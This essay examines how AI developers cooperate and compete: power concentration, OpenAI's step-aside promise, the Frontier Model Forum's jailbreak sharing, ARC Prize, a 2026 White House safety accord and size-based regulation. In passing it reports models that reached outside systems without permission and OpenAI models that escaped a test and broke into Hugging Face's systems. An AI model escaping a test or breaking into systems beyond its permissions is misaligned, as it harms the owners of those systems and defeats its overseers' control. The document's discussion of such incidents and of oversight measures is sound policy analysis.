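Forethought, a research organisation, is most worried that merging the projects into one would concentrate power. A lone project would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best systems to the public, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that its leaders had secretly made the AI loyal to themselves. The government could write rules against such abuses, but a project without rivals could abandon them more easily. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

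This comparison is between one giant project and several large ones. It is weaker support for having hundreds of tiny groups, because a group must understand a system quite well before it can expose its flaws. In 2016 Brockman defended spreading AI widely by arguing that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could restrain a bad one, but a volunteer group with eight rented chips does not have about the same capabilities as a large lab.

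Konwinski defends outsiders more broadly, arguing that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. People who accept the urn argument would reply that investigators can learn from a plane crash, but the worst kind of AI accident may leave nobody to learn from it. Outsiders can still find faults in weaker systems before anyone builds a stronger one, if the labs let them examine those systems.

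Large labs can also fall short on security and safety work. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system the year before, and that the company had told its staff but not the public. OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to a team studying how to control superintelligence, but the team dissolved in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get compute and that the company had prioritized products over safety. A large lab can afford specialists that a small project cannot, but they can do little if managers ignore their advice.

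### Motives, competence and promises

A developer may doubt another's motives, its ability to build AI safely, or its willingness to keep a promise once breaking it becomes profitable. Assessing each of these doubts takes different evidence, and much of it comes from people who wanted something from their readers.

The emails record real fear of concentrated power alongside a wish for talent, money and prestige. Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and wanted researchers to see the lab as a provider of public goods. Someone can use a principle to recruit people and also believe in it, so the emails prove mixed motives but not bad faith. Altman still argues that a handful of companies should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). He published that argument alongside OpenAI's announcement that it had filed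 to sell shares, so investors were among its readers.

Large and small developers both have self-interested motives. Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI when he sued it, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival. Large labs suspect some smaller companies of wanting to copy their models through distillation, while small developers suspect that large labs support regulation to keep others out.

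Letters are much weaker evidence of competence. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, and in the same email he asked for much more hardware. His forecast was too optimistic, while Musk's estimate that OpenAI had zero chance was too pessimistic. Staff numbers, security breaches and safety tests are better evidence of competence than what developers write about themselves or their rivals. At the trial, two former board members described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, which bears on whether a board can supervise a lab but not on whether its engineers can build a safe system.

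The record best supports the doubts about whether promises will be kept. Musk offered to cover any shortfall in $1 billion of funding for OpenAI but gave less than $45 million. OpenAI went from a non-profit to a company preparing to sell shares, and Brockman, who once wanted to keep the moral high ground by staying non-profit, testified that his stake is worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The second argument may well be true, but it also confirms the critics' fear that competition can override a developer's original plans.

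Private notes such as Brockman's are better evidence than announcements of what a person believed at the time, but the public has mostly seen passages that one side or the other chose to release. Even OpenAI's longer version of his notes omits some lines. The case also revealed this much correspondence from only one company. DeepMind's emails from 2015 might or might not show equal suspicion of OpenAI.

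A small project's clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose, using invented figures, that secrecy would earn a developer $1 million a year but lose it recruits worth $5 million, so it publishes. Ten years of publishing then reveal little about what it would do if secrecy became worth $500 million. OpenAI published most of its research while it was small, and few of the projects that now criticise it have ever made a discovery that would be worth that much if kept secret.

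## Agreements to cooperate and what became of them

Outsiders can compare a developer's later conduct with a written agreement. AI developers have made or proposed several such agreements since 2018, and most of them required the participants to give up little.

| Attempt | Who takes part | What they give up | Who checks | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI's race prize, 2018 | A small company and 59 entries | $15,000 and the entrants' time | Judges | Six prizes, no agreement between developers |
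| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI alone | Its place in the race, on certain conditions | OpenAI | No known use |
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Six large companies | Fees and some secrecy about flaws and threats | The members | Still running |
| ARC Prize, since 2024 | Anyone who enters | Secrecy about winning methods | The organisers | Winners publish |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six large companies | Some control over safety checks | Internal teams, outside auditors, board committees | Too early to say |
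| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Frontier developers, if Congress agrees | Some control over when to train | Government and outside evaluators | Proposal only |

### A small company tries to start cooperation

GoodAI is a company in Prague that wants to build human-level AI. Its founder, Marek Rosa, funded it with the profits from his video games, and in 2018 it had about 20 researchers. *Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018) describes how the company asked the public for ways to stop developers from neglecting safety, or breaking safety agreements, in their hurry to finish first.

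According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people from 41 countries registered for the contest and the company received 59 entries. The judges scored a shortlist on five criteria, including whether the developers concerned would accept the idea. Three winners received $3,000 each and three runners-up $2,000 each. One runner-up proposed self-regulation and another a guild of AI engineers. The judges found no complete solution. GoodAI planned a further round with stricter tests, but its *Round results* lists only this round and an earlier one on machine learning.

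GoodAI also brought five of the prizewinners together in Prague that August to discuss their ideas with guests from Nvidia, the American defence research agency DARPA and the United Nations. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with new technologies, held a meeting on AGI whose participants included two people each from GoodAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, recommended that developers start with concrete cooperation on low-stakes issues, so that they would have habits and structures to rely on when the stakes rose.

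These meetings did not commit anyone to anything. GoodAI could pay for ideas and conversation, but a large lab lost nothing by ignoring it. Any influence would be hard to trace, because a discussion can affect someone's later decisions without leaving a record. One participant, Tom Brown of Google Brain, later co-founded Anthropic.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

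OpenAI's promise applies to projects of any size, so a volunteer group with a working method would qualify. Access to OpenAI's chips could be worth more to such a group than any grant. A project that expects OpenAI to help rather than compete also has less reason to skimp on safety.

OpenAI alone decides whether a project is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed. If a rival put its own chance of success at 60% but OpenAI put it at 40%, for example, OpenAI would have no duty to stop competing. The rival could show OpenAI its results to prove its case, but if OpenAI remained unconvinced, the rival would have given its best ideas to a competitor.

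Keeping the promise has also become far more expensive. OpenAI was a non-profit without shareholders when it wrote the charter. By September 2026 it was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and investors who pay that price expect it to keep competing.

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found that they include no promise to step aside. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it doesn't specify who would stop. The old charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has neither repeated the promise nor clearly withdrawn it.

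### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI companies set up in July 2023. The Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An applicant must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes nearly every small project. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

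In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It covers weaknesses in models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and better safety procedures. The Forum's legal arrangements protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.

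A lab loses little by sharing such information. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and Gemini, Anthropic loses few customers by warning Google, and it may receive a similar warning later. In terms of the tool example, *d* is close to zero and *r* is positive. The members also have comparable amounts to offer one another. But the evidence of success comes from the Forum itself, which hasn't published how much each member contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether one of the six mostly receives information and shares little.

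A small project that runs an open model may face the same jailbreaks without the warnings that Forum members get. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It has a reasonable argument for caution, because attackers could use a list of working jailbreaks. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the list in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 6% with six recipients and 63% with a hundred. This argument doesn't apply to finished safety methods, which the Forum could publish.

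Closer cooperation between two members has been harder. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan for the two companies to test each other's models. According to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), they dropped the plan after it reached the contract stage. Ehsan sees a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That is too sweeping, since both companies still belong to the Forum. But letting a rival examine an unfinished model reveals much more than warning it about a jailbreak does.

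### Prize money for published methods

ARC Prize is a yearly contest based on puzzles in which software has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids changing. Anyone can enter, but winners have to publish their solutions.

The design lets a buyer judge an idea before hearing it. Ideas are normally hard to sell because buyers can't do this. The organisers run each entry on puzzles the entrants have never seen, so the score measures how well a method works before the team has to reveal it. Entries run without internet access and with little computing power, so nobody can win by calling a commercial model or renting more chips.

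ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in its 2025 contest. The best entry solved 24% of the puzzles on the private test, and nobody won the grand prize, which required 85%. The organisers awarded $50,000 for high scores and $87,500 for papers, or about $95 for each team that entered, so the contest attracted far more work than it paid for.

Later entrants used what earlier ones had published. The winning team, NVARC, improved on an approach from the ARChitects, who had the top score in 2024. NVARC also used parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that won first prize for papers in 2025.

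NVARC's members work for Nvidia, so employees of a very rich company do enter the contest under the ordinary rules. But ARC Prize tests large labs' closed models separately, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have all reported scores on its puzzles. These labs don't have to publish their methods, and they face no comparable limit on cost.

| System, December 2025 | Score | Cost per puzzle | What is public |
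|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 | The solution |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Score and cost |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Score and cost |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software from the start-up Poetiq | 54% | About $30 | Poetiq's software |

These scores are a year old, and the leading models have improved a lot since. The difference in terms is easier to explain than the difference in scores. Publishing a puzzle method doesn't reduce Nvidia's chip sales and may even increase them. A lab that found a general way to improve reasoning could earn far more by keeping it secret than by winning the $25,000 top prize for a score.

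The labs may also benefit from the contest's public material. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the contest's colour codes, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that Google's model had learned from ARC data, but can't tell whether anyone intended it. In return, the contest gets publicity whenever a lab reports a score.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

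Agreeing to slow down requires much more of developers than agreeing to share. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Both companies kept the right to redact some information. Fudenberg and Koh suggested this kind of access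 for catching a breach early, and each company had reason to expect the other to allow it too.

Competing labs that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law. Amodei wrote that the labs would need a narrow exemption for some safety discussions, but Altman did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

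On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint rests almost entirely on the companies' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Outsiders can trust a promise to slow down only if the labs make it openly, but a public promise also gives plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit.

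Eleven days later, leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its terms, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
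2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems without permission, so the companies already had reason to want better controls.

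The accord contains no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audit results, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also lets each company choose its own speed, so Gan expects no slowdown. No small project or Chinese developer signed it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

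### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, which is close to the urn argument. His plan would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

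*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the September call, but that the detailed plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Axios reported that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often to keep competitors out.

This suspicion predates the plan. When the White House obtained an earlier set of voluntary pledges in 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that smaller companies feared the cost of regulation would push them out and favour rich first movers. Fixed costs do have this effect. A hypothetical audit costing $10 million a year would equal about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but more than 70 times the volunteer group's yearly chip bill.

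The usual reply is that the law can place these duties on frontier developers alone. Anthropic (2026) proposed such a framework in June, which would require them to test the most capable models, hire outside evaluators and disclose incidents. If Congress kept to that limit, Anthropic and its largest rivals would pay for compliance and the volunteers would pay nothing.

That answers the simplest version of the charge, but companies can lose out even if they don't have to pay for an audit. In August the White House agreed with leading companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but did not publish it. Smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, which spares their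 developers a review of up to 30 days but also denies them the approval. Neolabs have another reason to worry, because a company that grows past a threshold takes on new duties just as it becomes a serious competitor.

Whether Sacks's accusation is fair therefore depends less on Amodei's motives than on how a frontier developer is defined and who can change that definition later.

### How size thresholds spare small projects

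California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets rules for frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for Anthropic.

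New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers of open models below that threshold are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork.

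At the prices used earlier, a training run at the European threshold would cost about $14 million, a tenth as much as one at the Californian threshold. The run would take the volunteers' eight chips about 100 years. Training BLOOM took a twenty-fifth as much computation as the European threshold.

The thresholds also spare some well-funded companies. Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars but no revenue, so it would apparently avoid California's heavier duties even if it trained a frontier model. If Kaplan's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below 10²⁶ operations, so California's rules for new frontier models may not apply to them. Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold weaker every year. California's technology department must review the definitions annually from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

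Reporting rules can reveal information that voluntary reporting would not. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI informed the European regulator as well as the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A similar accident at a developer below the threshold might stay secret.

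### Free-riding below the threshold

Whether an exemption encourages free-riding depends on the duty. A small project that doesn't have to publish a safety plan can still read the plans that large labs publish, but the money it saves barely helps it catch up with them. Exemption from a limit on speed encourages free-riding more, because an exempt project can keep going while the others slow down.

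SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that very large developers could use for frontier research and delay their use of new models to automate that research. The limits would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Discovery Loop was founded to automate research, but it would probably be exempt for now because it has raised only $1.2 billion in total.

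An exempt developer could in theory overtake the large labs. Suppose that waiting periods delay the labs by 75 days twice a year, or about five months a year. An exempt developer that starts four months behind and keeps its old pace would catch up in about ten months. The four-month gap is based on the recent gap between the best open-weight and closed models, but the example exaggerates the danger. Amodei's waiting period would stop only one use of a new model, not all research. Developers that learn from the leaders' models and papers would probably slow down too. And a developer that reached the frontier by spending heavily would cross the threshold and have to wait too.

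A project that reaches the frontier cheaply is a harder case. It might discover a much better training method, or download a powerful model and modify it. Under European guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the model. A few hobbyists who removed a model's safeguards would use far less. Unlike a rich player in the threshold games, a large lab can't make up for what such a project fails to do.

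Lawmakers could use capability tests alongside thresholds for compute and spending. The tests would catch a dangerous model that was cheap to build, but somebody would have to pay for them, and a volunteer group might not know in advance that its model needed testing. A public testing service could cover the cost without exempting the model.

### Where cooperation lasted

The Forum has survived for more than three years and ARC Prize for more than two. In both, participants mostly share things they lose little by sharing. Both also have a way to deal with free-riders. The Forum controls who can join, and ARC Prize pays only those who publish. OpenAI's promise to step aside has neither feature. Keeping it would mean giving up the company's main business, and nobody else has to offer anything in return.

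Equal size seems to help when participants have to help each other in return, as in the Forum and the commitments on evaluators. ARC Prize works without it because a third party pays, and so did BigScience, because the French government provided the computing time. A small project may therefore do better with a sponsor who rewards open work than with a large lab's promise of mutual help.

Agreements that require little of developers are the easiest to keep, so their survival is weak evidence that more demanding ones would last. None of the attempts since 2018 has yet held developers to a limit on how fast they develop AI. The pressure on any such limit may also grow. OpenAI predicts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that competition among developers and nations will become stronger as AI speeds up its own development.
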